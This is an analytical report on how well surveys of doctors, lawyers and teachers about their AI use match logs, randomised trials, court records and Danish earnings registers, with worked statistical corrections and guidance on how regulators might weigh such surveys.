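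How much time an AI scribe saves also depends on what it replaces. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a study that compared AI scribes with human ones in one emergency department. For adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with the AI and 1.8 with a human scribe. At UW Health, the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe has fallen from 250 to 35 since the trial. The hospital saves money, but doctors who used to have a human scribe may now do more of the writing.

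### Trials with lawyers

Few trials have tested practising lawyers. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes one exception, an experiment by the economist David Autor and six Google researchers. The experiment followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. Other attorneys scored their test drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to the AI tool raised quality by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, which would move a median lawyer to about the 65th percentile.

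Blind scoring guards against biased marking but doesn't correct for dropouts, and only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the whole trial. If lawyers who disliked the tool were more likely to leave the AI group, the remaining results would make it look better than it is. Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool, and the firms do patent work for Google.

Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports on a study in which lawyers worked with or without AI for 90 days, then all reviewed a patent application without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI showed better judgement than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, and their scores varied more. This is one of the few direct tests of skill loss, which worries many of the physicians in the AMA's survey.

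The result for juniors is very uncertain. A Korean forum summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), puts the seniors' gain at 0.45 standard deviations and notes that only 24 juniors did the review, 7 of them in the control group. With 17 people in one group and 7 in the other, the margin of error in standard deviations is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{17}+\frac{1}{7}} \approx 0.88$$

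The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much. The trial had a control group of seven, so it does not prove that AI stops young lawyers learning.

Most other trials used law students, who are easier to recruit than lawyers but are at best a stand-in for them. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some students GPT-4 and found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out in a commentary that participants were more satisfied with tasks on which they used AI, even where it hadn't improved their work. A satisfaction survey would therefore not have shown which tasks AI had helped them do better.

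Newer tools did better. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students completed six tasks with Vincent AI (a legal research tool), OpenAI's o1-preview or no AI. BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* gives the number of students as 127. Both tools improved quality, and they raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on five of the six tasks. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), students using Vincent AI produced about as many invented facts as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Both tools are now old, so current products may have different error rates.

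The form of the AI's help can matter as much as the model. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. A survey that asks lawyers whether they "use AI" doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper's own randomised trial tested a custom assistant for checking default judgments, which courts can issue when someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit. The assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate.

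These results mostly agree with what legal professionals report. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a field study in which 90 percent of legal aid professionals reported higher productivity after a month with generative AI. Given the size of the gains among students, most of these professionals were probably right. But some gains in speed come without any gain in quality, which matters to clients who need a correct answer.

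The evidence on students' skills is also more encouraging than the usual fears would suggest. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of work did better in later stages, even after they lost access to it. The trial had about 100 students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. But a single exercise can't show how five years of delegating research would affect a young lawyer.

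### What court records can show

Trials of AI tools are a poor way to find lawyers who file invented cases in court, because the tasks are artificial and nobody is harmed. Some of these lawyers appear in court records. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Courts in many countries have since dealt with similar filings, and the researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of the decisions.

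A court decision is much stronger evidence that a particular error happened than a survey answer is, since a judge has usually confirmed that the cited case doesn't exist. But it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen, because an error enters the record only if somebody checks the citation, the judge mentions it in a decision and whoever compiles the database finds that decision. If each step happened half the time, the database would contain one error in eight. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they probably differ between a busy local court and a supreme court.

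The number of cases can grow without lawyers becoming more careless, because more of them now use AI. In 8am's surveys, the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 31 to 69 percent in about a year. If each user made as many mistakes as before, bad filings would have more than doubled. Many of the people caught are litigants representing themselves, so a regulator of solicitors has to count them separately before drawing any conclusion about the profession.

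### Teachers and their pupils

The 31 percent cut in planning time that Ofsted cited comes from a trial by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods in English schools. The trial involved 259 science teachers at 68 secondary schools. Teachers in one group used ChatGPT, with a guide, to plan lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13, and spent about 56 minutes a week planning them. Teachers in the other group avoided generative AI and spent about 82 minutes. Reviewers who compared a sample of the lesson materials found no clear difference in quality.

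The teachers recorded their own time, so this is a randomised comparison of self-reports. It's better evidence than asking teachers how much time AI saves them, because they only had to note how long they had spent. They did know which group they were in, and the ChatGPT users may have expected to be quicker. But that would explain the whole difference only if the ChatGPT users had left out nearly a third of their planning time, which seems unlikely.

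Saving 25 minutes cuts a 50-hour week by less than 1 percent, which helps explain why more British teachers said AI had eased their workload than said they worked fewer hours.

The trial did not test whether pupils learned more. There is no equivalent test for classroom teachers, so the closest evidence comes from tutors. In a randomised trial of Tutor CoPilot, a Stanford University AI tool that suggests replies to tutors during online lessons, pupils whose tutors had the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. But online tutoring is very different from teaching a class of 30, and help with replies during a lesson is different from help with planning one. The result gives some reason to hope that teachers can improve learning by using AI, but it is weak evidence about the lesson plans and worksheets for which most teachers seem to use it.

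### What short trials miss

Even a good trial can miss rare harm. Physicians in the UCLA trial used a scribe in about 15,000 visits, and the researchers learned of one mild safety event and no serious ones. Suppose serious harm has probability $p$ in each visit. The chance of seeing none in $n$ visits is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 15,000 visits, the trial is compatible with serious harm in as many as one visit in 5,000. UW Health says its clinicians have created 208,447 notes with the scribe. At that rate, about 40 of them would have led to serious harm.

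That calculation assumes that someone noticed and reported every case. The UCLA physicians said that their scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions or wrong pronouns. A missing symptom is harder to spot than a wrong pronoun, particularly for a doctor who has seen 15 other patients since. UW Health used an AI model to grade 7,966 notes, which scored an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. Grading every kind of note catches errors that doctors don't report, though the grader may miss some of the same things the scribe missed.

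Trials are also too short to show how skills change over a career. A three-month trial is long in this field. Rotenstein and colleagues have reliable estimates for only about five months after adoption, and they point out that writing notes is part of how trainee doctors learn. If that learning suffers, the evidence might not appear until those doctors are treating patients alone.

All the scribe studies with a comparison group described above took place in large American academic systems. In the Wisconsin study, participants also had to be willing to use the technology, own an Apple device and see at least 20 patients a week. Randomisation makes the comparison between these clinicians fair, but the results may not hold for a sceptical GP in a small British practice.

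Trial results also go out of date. UCLA's trial ended in January 2025, and its results appeared in a journal nearly 11 months later. Afshar and Baumann warn that a supplier can change an AI scribe without notice, so the product in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. They now monitor the tool's performance on a rolling two-week basis.

### People who won't work without AI

Trials can also have the same selection problems as surveys. The clearest example again comes from software developers, because no equivalent evidence exists yet for the three professions. After its trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers, METR (2026) began a new one in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR again randomized whether developers could use AI on each task.

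By February 2026 METR no longer trusted the results. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR prohibited AI.

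A trial understates AI's average benefit if developers keep out some of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose that half of a developer's tasks take 60 percent less time with AI and the other half take 5 percent less. The average saving per task is 32.5 percent. If the developer keeps half of the first group out of the trial, the average saving among the remaining tasks is about 23 percent. Random assignment can't correct for this because the missing tasks never enter the trial.

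In METR's raw estimates, AI cut task time by 18 percent for developers who had also been in the earlier trial (interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for new recruits (from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase). METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Most surveys have the opposite bias, because enthusiasts are more likely to answer and may overstate their gains. If an official compared METR's 4 percent with a survey in which developers claim to be three times as fast, the first figure would probably be too low and the second too high.

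Researchers who study doctors may soon face the same difficulty. Afshar and Baumann's team interviewed ten of the clinicians after the Wisconsin trial, and nearly all said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if the hospital took the scribe away. A stepped-wedge trial avoids some of this resistance because participants wait for a tool rather than give one up. But that works only if they don't already have the tool, and by early 2026 at least 72 percent of the physicians in the AMA's survey already used AI for something. METR suggests running shorter experiments with better pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Either change would make refusal less likely, but would also make the work less like an ordinary week.

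### Where outcomes support the surveys

In all three professions, outcome evidence tends to show effects in the same direction as those reported in surveys, but smaller. The evidence is strongest for clinicians, where researchers have logs, control groups and standard questionnaires. Much of the evidence on lawyers comes from students, and the evidence on teachers comes mainly from one trial of planning time.

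| What practitioners report | What trials and records show |
|---|---|
| Clinicians: scribes save documentation time | Confirmed for some products, but the savings are modest |
| Clinicians: scribes cut after-hours work by close to an hour | Much smaller in the logs, and possibly nothing |
| Clinicians: work is less exhausting with a scribe | Confirmed in two randomised trials, using questionnaires |
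| Legal professionals: AI makes them more productive | Confirmed mainly in law students; better drafts from patent lawyers |
| Lawyers: AI gives wrong answers | Court records confirm that it happens, but not how often |
| Teachers: AI eases workload | Less planning time, which teachers recorded themselves |

The table has no row for whether patients get healthier, clients win more cases or pupils in ordinary classrooms learn more. Practitioners have opinions about all three, but officials currently have almost nothing to check those opinions against.

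## Methods for combining surveys with logs and outcomes

Researchers can check practitioners' answers against logs or outcome records in three main ways. They can compare a survey of one group with records of another, check a small part of a large survey and use the results to correct the rest, or join each person's answers to that person's records (data linkage). Linkage gives the strongest evidence and comparing separate groups gives the weakest, but linkage requires personal data, which is often hard to get.

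### Comparing separate groups

Many comparisons of surveys with logs use different people for each, as Anthropic did when it compared its interviews with Claude conversations. Any gap between the survey answers and the logs may then come from differences between the groups rather than from mistaken answers.

Matching survey and log data by occupation helps a little. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) compares Claude users' worries with "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks for which people already use Claude. For every 10-point increase in exposure, the share of respondents who felt that AI threatened their own job rose by 1.3 points. Elementary school teachers, for example, worried less than software engineers. The survey didn't ask for people's occupations, so Anthropic had Claude infer them from what people wrote, and acknowledges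 that some inferences could be wrong.

Even if every inference were correct, this would be a finding about occupations rather than individuals. Engineers could worry more than teachers while the heaviest users in each occupation worried least. A later Anthropic survey that linked answers to each person's own use found something similar, with people who more often handed whole tasks to Claude being more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay and job security over the next year. The two studies measured use and worry differently, so they don't contradict each other. But an official who had read the first as a finding about individuals would have wrongly predicted the second study's result.

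Surveying one group and checking the logs of another can be enough to estimate average misreporting. A ministry could ask a random thousand teachers whether they used its approved chatbot last week, and count how many of another random thousand logged in. If 50 percent say yes and 35 percent logged in, teachers over-report by about 15 points on average. The ministry still wouldn't know which teachers had over-reported, or whether some had under-reported.

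### Correcting a large survey with a small checked sample

A validation subsample is a small group of respondents whose answers researchers check against records. It shows how often people answer wrongly, and researchers can use that to correct the whole survey. They need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real users who say that they use AI, and specificity is the share of real non-users who say that they don't. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect disease tests, then gives

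$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{reported share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In an invented survey, 60 percent of doctors say they use AI. The validation subsample suggests that only 70 percent of users admit it, perhaps because their hospital disapproves, and that 98 percent of non-users answer correctly. The corrected share is

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.98 - 1}{0.70 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.58}{0.68} \approx 85 \text{ percent}$$

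If 85.3 percent of the doctors use AI and 70 percent of those users say so, the users who say so make up 59.7 percent of all respondents. Another 0.3 percent are non-users who wrongly say yes, so 60 percent of respondents report using AI.

The result depends heavily on the 70 percent:

| Share of users who admit it | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 60% | 100% |
| 65% | 92% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 75% | 79% |
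| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 66% |

Below 60 percent, the formula gives an answer above 100 percent, which means that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

Validation subsamples are usually small, so their sampling error matters. If the 70 percent came from 100 doctors known to use AI, the margin of error would put the true figure between 61 and 79 percent, and the corrected share could be from 75 to 98 percent. With 400 such doctors, the corrected share would fall between 80 and 91 percent. A larger main survey would hardly narrow this range.

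Specificity matters more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5 percent of doctors report pasting patient records into a public chatbot. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the corrected share is about 4 percent. If only 95 percent of the doctors who had not done this answered correctly, perhaps because some misread the question, the corrected share would be zero.

Researchers can't safely borrow these figures from another group. The list experiment with Vietnamese students implied that only about a third of those who had cheated with AI admitted it when asked directly. In January 2026, 52 percent of British GPs in Blease's survey reported using generative AI. If GPs admitted their use at the same rate as those students, the formula would put the true share above 150 percent.

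The records also have to be complete and accurate. If researchers had only ChatGPT's logs, a solicitor who truthfully reported using Claude would count as a non-user who answered wrongly, and the formula would make the corrected share too low. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a study of AI in the Danish labour market, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found that the occupations workers reported matched those in official registers for 87 percent of respondents. They attribute the rest mainly to errors in the registers, because employers often don't update the occupation code when an employee changes role.

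The formula also does not correct for a biased sample. The 85 percent describes only the doctors who responded. If users were three times as likely as non-users to respond, the share of users in the whole profession would be 66 percent, and the raw figure of 60 percent would be closer to the truth than the corrected one. This is because under-reporting and volunteer bias would partly cancel out in the raw figure, and the formula removes only the under-reporting.

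### Linking answers to each person's use

Researchers who link each person's survey answers to their logs can see who answered wrongly, as well as how many people did. The UCSF team did this for physicians with scribes, and Anthropic has done it on a larger scale with its Economic Index Survey. Anthropic launched the survey in April and each month invites a small random selection of Claude users with personal accounts at least two weeks old (Anthropic, 2026). For the first linked results, it randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

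Only 12 percent of the 9,700 people in the sample were women, and about 30 percent had computing or mathematical jobs, which account for 4 percent of US employment. How much this imbalance matters depends on the question. Among people in similar occupations, the share of sessions that were automated, meaning Claude did a task with little input, was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. If that gap held more widely, the average share would be only about 3 points lower in a sample that was half women. But a result for all 9,700 people could be a poor guide to nurses or primary school teachers, who are probably scarce in the sample.

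Twenty sessions are also a small sample of one person's habits. Someone who automates half of all their sessions could easily show anything from 28 to 72 percent. Averages over thousands of people remain accurate, but this noise weakens correlations between use and survey answers, so the real relationships may be stronger than the published ones. Excluding people with fewer than five sessions reduces the noise but leaves out light users.

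Anthropic's comparison of reported and observed exposure can't show whether people's answers were accurate. Reported exposure is how much of their work people said AI could already do without help. It was consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupations, which measures what people do with Claude. Some people may have exaggerated, but the figures could differ even if everybody was right, because they measure different things. Anthropic adds that not everybody does every task in their occupation, and that the survey disproportionately reached people who use AI more. Yet it concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for", which turns an opinion about AI's abilities into a claim about use. The comparison also uses figures for whole occupations rather than each respondent's own use, so it gains nothing from linking the survey to the logs.

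The results that do use the linkage are more informative, but they don't establish causation. People who automate more may be more optimistic because they benefit more, or they may have been keen on AI to begin with. Anthropic found that controlling for how long people had used Claude made little difference, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation.

The survey also offers some evidence about skill loss. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they learn more with AI, and the share was about the same among people who automate a lot and people who automate little. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic points out that these are self-assessments and that skills could still erode. Its logs can't settle this because they don't show how well people work without Claude.

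### Danish teachers and lawyers

Denmark has much better outcome data. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with the national statistics office, Statistics Denmark, which can write to every Dane through an official digital mailbox. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, it invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers and legal professionals, to take a survey on AI chatbots. In 2024, 22 percent completed it. The researchers could link 98 percent of those responses to monthly records of earnings and hours.

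The registers also cover people who ignored the invitation, so the researchers could see who was missing. Respondents were about three years older than the average person invited and earned about 3 percent more. The researchers also randomly varied the lottery prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. If AI users were keener to respond, the extra people attracted by a bigger prize should use AI less. The biggest prize raised the response rate from 20 to 23 percent. In 2024, reported use at work was about 2 percentage points lower among respondents offered one of the two biggest prizes, a larger difference than chance would usually produce, but the 2023 survey showed no clear difference. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that the groups don't differ systematically. That seems fair, since they compared several characteristics and a few will differ by chance. More surveys could copy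 this test, which requires only prizes of different sizes.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users whose employers didn't, but the registers show that those users already earned more before ChatGPT came out. A survey that asked about pay would have found the same gap, and readers would probably have credited it to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how pay changed after November 2022 and found no difference between users and non-users. They rule out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots daily, or who reported saving over an hour on each day of use, had no detectable gain in earnings.

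Anyone citing this research should check which version they are using. The 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, uses the same two surveys and has a limit of 1 percent, which the news site The Decoder reported. The March 2026 version has a looser limit of 2 percent.

| Occupation | Users who report saving any time | Average saving, as a share of working hours | How collective agreements set pay |
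|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 64% | 0.7% | 96% centrally |
| Legal professionals | 78% | 2.6% | 95% within the firm |
| All 11 occupations | 76% | 3.0% | Mixed |

The reported time savings could be real even though the study found no effect on pay. Danish teachers on a central pay scale earn the same whether or not they save time. Their reported savings average about 17 minutes in a 40-hour week, and the study could not have detected an effect that small even if pay had risen in proportion. The lack of a pay effect is more informative about legal professionals, because they reported saving about an hour a week and mostly negotiate pay within their firms, but estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

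Saving time with AI doesn't necessarily reduce working hours. Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks. Ten percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work because of AI, largely monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. A survey that asks only users about AI's effects would miss that work.

Workers' answers about pay agreed with the registers. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked them directly, 97.7 percent of users said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. This question is much easier to answer than how long a task would have taken without AI, because people know what they are paid.

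The researchers also linked people to their colleagues. Users who said their employer encouraged AI were 10 percentage points more likely to report saving time. When the researchers used colleagues' answers to measure encouragement instead, the difference fell to about 5 points and could have been due to chance. One explanation is that people who like AI both notice encouragement and report savings. A hospital or school could run the same check without official records if several people from each workplace respond.

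### Objections to the Danish study

The most serious objection to the study in late 2026 is that its data end in December 2024. *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026) reports that the share of Danes using generative AI professionally rose from just under 24 percent in October 2023 to just over 56 percent in December 2025. AI agents have also improved greatly since the study. The study is good evidence about chatbots in their first two years, but weak evidence about AI's effect on pay now.

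Another objection is that workers chose whether to use chatbots, and those already heading for a raise may have been quicker to try them. The monthly records show that users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT was released, and the main estimates are adjusted for that.

The comparison could also miss effects shared by users and non-users. If AI held down pay equally for all lawyers, the difference between the two groups would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations kept a steady share of total Danish earnings, about 20 percent, and that 99.5 percent of non-users noticed no effect on their pay. This is fairly convincing evidence against large effects, although the combined share could stay steady even if one occupation's share fell.

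The registers did show that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT came out, though not into teaching, which requires years of training. AI may have helped people change jobs, or people in new jobs may have found chatbots especially useful. Either way, the method can detect a difference when there is one, which makes the estimate of zero effect on pay more believable.

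### Consent and privacy

Linking surveys to other data requires people to trust researchers with their records as well as their answers. The Danish invitation explained that taking part was voluntary, that Statistics Denmark would keep answers confidential and that researchers would use the data only for statistics and science. It didn't mention joining the answers to earnings records, although it included a link to a fuller privacy policy. Anthropic announced that it would combine answers with usage data, and it asks people to opt in before it publishes their de-identified responses. But it also uses the survey data to improve its models and services. A lawyer might accept these terms from a statistics office but refuse them from an AI company.

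If many people refuse, those who agree may be unusually open about their AI use, and a validation subsample made up of them will mislead. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 doctors who use AI for permission to check their records:

- 600 agree, of whom 90 percent had admitted in the survey that they use AI.
- 400 refuse, of whom only 40 percent had admitted it.

Overall, 700 of the 1,000 admitted it, so the true sensitivity is 70 percent, as in the earlier example. But the researchers can check only the first group, so they would estimate a sensitivity of 90 percent. The formula would then give 66 percent for the profession instead of 85 percent.

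Researchers have survey answers both from people who agree to have them linked to other records and from people who refuse, so they can at least check whether the two groups report different levels of AI use. If those who refuse report much less, they either use AI less or hide it more. The survey answers alone can't show which, but a total from the usage logs might. A hospital could release the number of its doctors who used its AI tool in a month without identifying anybody, and researchers could compare the share that represents with the share among those who agreed. The problem hardly arose in Denmark because researchers could link nearly every complete response, though most people invited to take the survey didn't respond.

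Asking for permission can also change the answers. A doctor who knows that researchers will see the log may answer more carefully, or may leave out something the employer forbids. An outside body could reduce worry about the employer by linking the answers to the logs and removing names, so that the employer never sees anyone's answers.

### When the sources disagree

When a survey disagrees with logs or outcome data, a reader should check whether the sources measure the same thing before deciding which is wrong. They may differ in the people covered, the date, the definition of use or the outcome measured.

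For example, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings rose in American occupations highly exposed to AI. The Danish researchers found no such rise, but they compared people within the same occupation, whereas Chen and colleagues compared occupations with one another. If AI made every law firm more profitable and all lawyers got a raise, the American method would detect it and the main Danish comparison would not. The steady share of earnings makes a large raise of that kind unlikely in Denmark, but the two countries may simply differ. Averaging the two results would not give an accurate figure for either country.

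A third finding seems to conflict as well. The economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026) that the latest economy-wide figures showed signs of productivity gains from AI. All three findings could be correct. Productivity is output per hour, and it can rise without any change in pay if employers or their clients keep the gains. The Danish records also stop more than a year earlier.

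A log and a survey sometimes set limits on the true figure. Suppose a hospital's log shows that 35 percent of its doctors used the approved chatbot last month, while 60 percent say in a survey that they used some AI tool for work. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The log gives a minimum for AI use because it misses every other product, and the higher survey figure may be accurate if many doctors use other tools. The hospital could check this by asking doctors which tools they used and comparing their answers about the approved chatbot with the log.

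Averaging makes sense when the sources measure the same thing and their errors are unrelated. If two equally large random samples of solicitors taken in the same month show 48 and 54 percent using AI, 51 percent is a better estimate than either. But similar results from three volunteer surveys don't outweigh a different result from a random sample, because all three may be wrong in the same direction.

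## How regulators and AI companies should weigh a survey

Regulators writing AI rules often have to rely on surveys, because few countries can link survey answers to official records as Denmark does, and trials take months to run and longer to publish. How much a survey should count depends partly on why officials are consulting practitioners. Practitioners may know facts that officials don't. They also have to live with the rules, which gives them some claim to be heard even when they have the facts wrong.

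### Three views of what the answers are worth

Professional bodies and unions argue that practitioners' views deserve special standing. The American Medical Association told the US Senate's health committee that physicians should be full partners from an AI tool's design to its use in clinics, and that clinical experts are "uniquely qualified" to determine whether a tool is valid for a given purpose. The American Nurses Association has called for nurse-led rules and lists unclear liability among its concerns. In 2024, National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, reported survey findings that AI often contradicts nurses' judgement and threatens patient safety, and its president, Deborah Burger, called for an immediate pause on introducing AI in health care.

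The best argument for giving weight to practitioners' views is that they are responsible for the work they use AI to do. A doctor signs the note that an AI scribe drafted, and a solicitor answers to the court for a case that an AI tool invented. Practitioners may also see local harm early. If a scribe keeps mishearing drug names in a particular accent, the nurses in one clinic could notice months before anyone finds the problem in national data.

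A less sympathetic view is that self-report should count for little once somebody can measure behaviour. Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues (2006), in *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, give the main reason, which is that health systems want to change what clinicians do, not what they report doing. They also warn that self-reported behaviour is likely to exaggerate what a programme achieves. They don't fully hold this view themselves, because they accept stated intentions as a reasonable stand-in while researchers are still developing a programme. But the UCSF scribe study supports it, at least for time savings, since physicians' answers barely predicted whose logged time had fallen.

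Others think the weight should depend on the claim. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to benchmarks, trials and usage data, because they are cheap and can answer some questions that no other method can. Eysenbach (2004), who edited a medical journal that had to decide which web surveys to publish, took a similar view. He wrote in *Improving the Quality of Web Surveys* that "every biased sample is an unbiased sample of another target population". A poll on a news site, for example, accurately describes the visitors who chose to vote in it, though an official may not need to know about those people.

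Much of this disagreement is about legitimacy rather than accuracy. Even if perfect records showed that scribes were safe, nurses could still object that nobody had asked them before changing their work. Consulting nurses doesn't replace checking the scribe's notes, because a scribe could leave out allergies even if every nurse had agreed to the change.

The AMA's phrase "uniquely qualified" is a claim about accuracy, and physicians don't seem to apply it to one another. In the AMA's survey, they rated independent validation of a tool's safety as far more important to adoption than its use by physicians they know. When asked what evidence they look for, half chose peer-reviewed literature and 40 percent chose clinical trials.

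Legitimacy is also a reason to consult patients, clients and pupils, since they suffer most from mistakes. They seldom have an association with a mailing list, so a regulator that relies on practitioner surveys will tend to hear from the better organised side. Surveys also give practitioners a limited say, because they can answer only the sponsor's questions, whereas an open consultation lets them raise other issues. When a survey is used as evidence of what is true, its weight should depend on the claim it is meant to support.

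### What doctors want from regulators

The AMA's 2026 survey shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of claim. Physicians ranked seven regulatory actions by whether they "would increase trust in AI and the likelihood that you adopt AI tools" (1,419 answers).

| Regulatory action | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Clear liability frameworks | 3.0 |
| Monitoring after release, including incident reports and audits | 3.4 |
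| More oversight of AI medical devices | 3.6 |
| More oversight of AI tools that are not medical devices | 4.1 |
| Rules on insurers' use of AI to judge whether care is necessary | 4.4 |
| Rules on patients' consent to AI | 4.7 |
| Rules on telling patients about AI | 4.8 |

If physicians had ranked the actions at random, each would have averaged 4.0, and one physician in seven would have put liability first. In fact 31 percent did. The average rank that the other 69 percent gave it was about

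$$\frac{3.0 - 0.31 \times 1}{0.69} \approx 3.9$$

Liability is the top priority for a large minority of physicians and a middling one for many others. The AMA doesn't explain how it found its respondents, but the ranking is still good evidence of what doctors want, because the bias in who answered would have to be large if liability belonged at the bottom of the list.

The AMA's ranking is poor evidence of what protects patients. The AMA asked about trust and adoption, and a law that shielded doctors from an unsafe tool's mistakes could increase both. Doctors also have a personal stake in the answer. "Clear" liability could mean that the supplier pays, that the hospital pays, or that the doctor pays but knows it in advance, and presumably few physicians wanted the last of these. Moving liability to suppliers might make them test their products more carefully, but it might also make doctors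 check the drafts less carefully, and the ranking can't show which effect would be larger.

A reader can test this with the likelihood ratio. Doctors would probably rank liability near the top even if liability law made no difference to patients, so the ratio is close to 1 and the result should hardly change anyone's belief about safety. The low rankings are weak evidence too. Consent and disclosure rules, at the bottom of the list, take up doctors' time and mainly benefit patients, who might well have ranked them higher.

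In its summary, the AMA calls liability and monitoring "top regulatory priorities" without mentioning that the question was about trust and adoption. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that the association adopted policies in June to demand transparency, audits and physician oversight. The survey's list included audits, as part of monitoring, but not physician oversight, so the ranking doesn't show whether doctors want oversight more or less than clear liability.

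### Do practitioners do what they say they will?

Officials often want to know how practitioners would respond to a new tool or rule, but surveys can ask only about intentions. In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues surveyed 941 physicians linked to American residency programmes. Of the 795 whose workplace did not allow AI, or who didn't know whether it did, 82 percent said they would use it if they could. Of the 146 whose workplace allowed AI, only 77 (53 percent) reported using it. The two groups may differ, and some of the 146 may have had permission but no suitable tool. Still, an official who forecast use from the 82 percent would probably have overestimated it.

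*Assessing mental health clinicians’ intentions to adopt evidence-based treatments* cites a meta-analysis of 422 studies, mostly of the general population, that found an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behaviour. That is quite strong for psychology, but it leaves more than 70 percent of the variation in behaviour unexplained. The paper also cites 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour changed by 0.36 as a result, a little over half as much.

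How well clinicians' intentions predict their behaviour depends heavily on who measures the behaviour. Eccles and colleagues found ten studies, covering 1,623 health professionals. In all five that used self-reported behaviour, intentions were a statistically significant predictor. Where researchers observed the behaviour or took it from records, its correlations with intentions ranged from −0.42 to 0.52, with a median of 0.14.

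One of the ten studies used both self-reports and observation on the same 120 hospital nurses. Their intention to follow hand hygiene rules correlated at 0.39 with how often they said they did so, but only at 0.09 with how often observers saw them do it. Squaring these correlations, intention accounted for 15 percent of the variation in reported behavior and about 1 percent of the variation in observed behavior. The nurses' answers were fairly consistent with one another but almost useless for predicting which nurses would clean their hands.

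The contrast is probably less extreme across all clinical work. In most of the studies with observed or recorded behaviour, the question about intention didn't closely match the behaviour measured, which would weaken any correlation. Several were also very small. But most studies in this field rely on self-reported behaviour. In a later review, *What are health professionals’ intentions toward using research and products of research*, seven of the nine studies that linked intention to behaviour used self-reports. Only 16 of the 76 studies in *Healthcare professionals' intentions and behaviours* followed people over time to predict their behaviour.

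Stated intentions are therefore better for comparing proposals than for forecasting how many people will comply. They should work best for a specific action that practitioners control themselves, since a doctor who intends to use an AI scribe can't until the hospital buys one. In an early 2026 AMA survey, 70 percent of physicians who thought AI research summaries relevant to their practice said they already used them or expected to within the year. If the next survey repeats the question, readers can compare that figure with the share who report using them.

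### What publishers of surveys should disclose

Two reporting standards cover most of what an official needs to know before trusting a survey. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a body for survey researchers, revised its code in June 2026. According to AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), researchers should disclose the following as soon as they release results:

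- who sponsored the survey, who carried it out and when
- the exact wording of the questions, plus anything respondents saw beforehand that might have influenced them
- where the sample came from, and whether it was a probability sample, a group of volunteers or the output of an AI model
- whether respondents received any payment
- how many people answered, and how the researchers weighted the results, or that they didn't
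- any use of AI to collect or process the answers.

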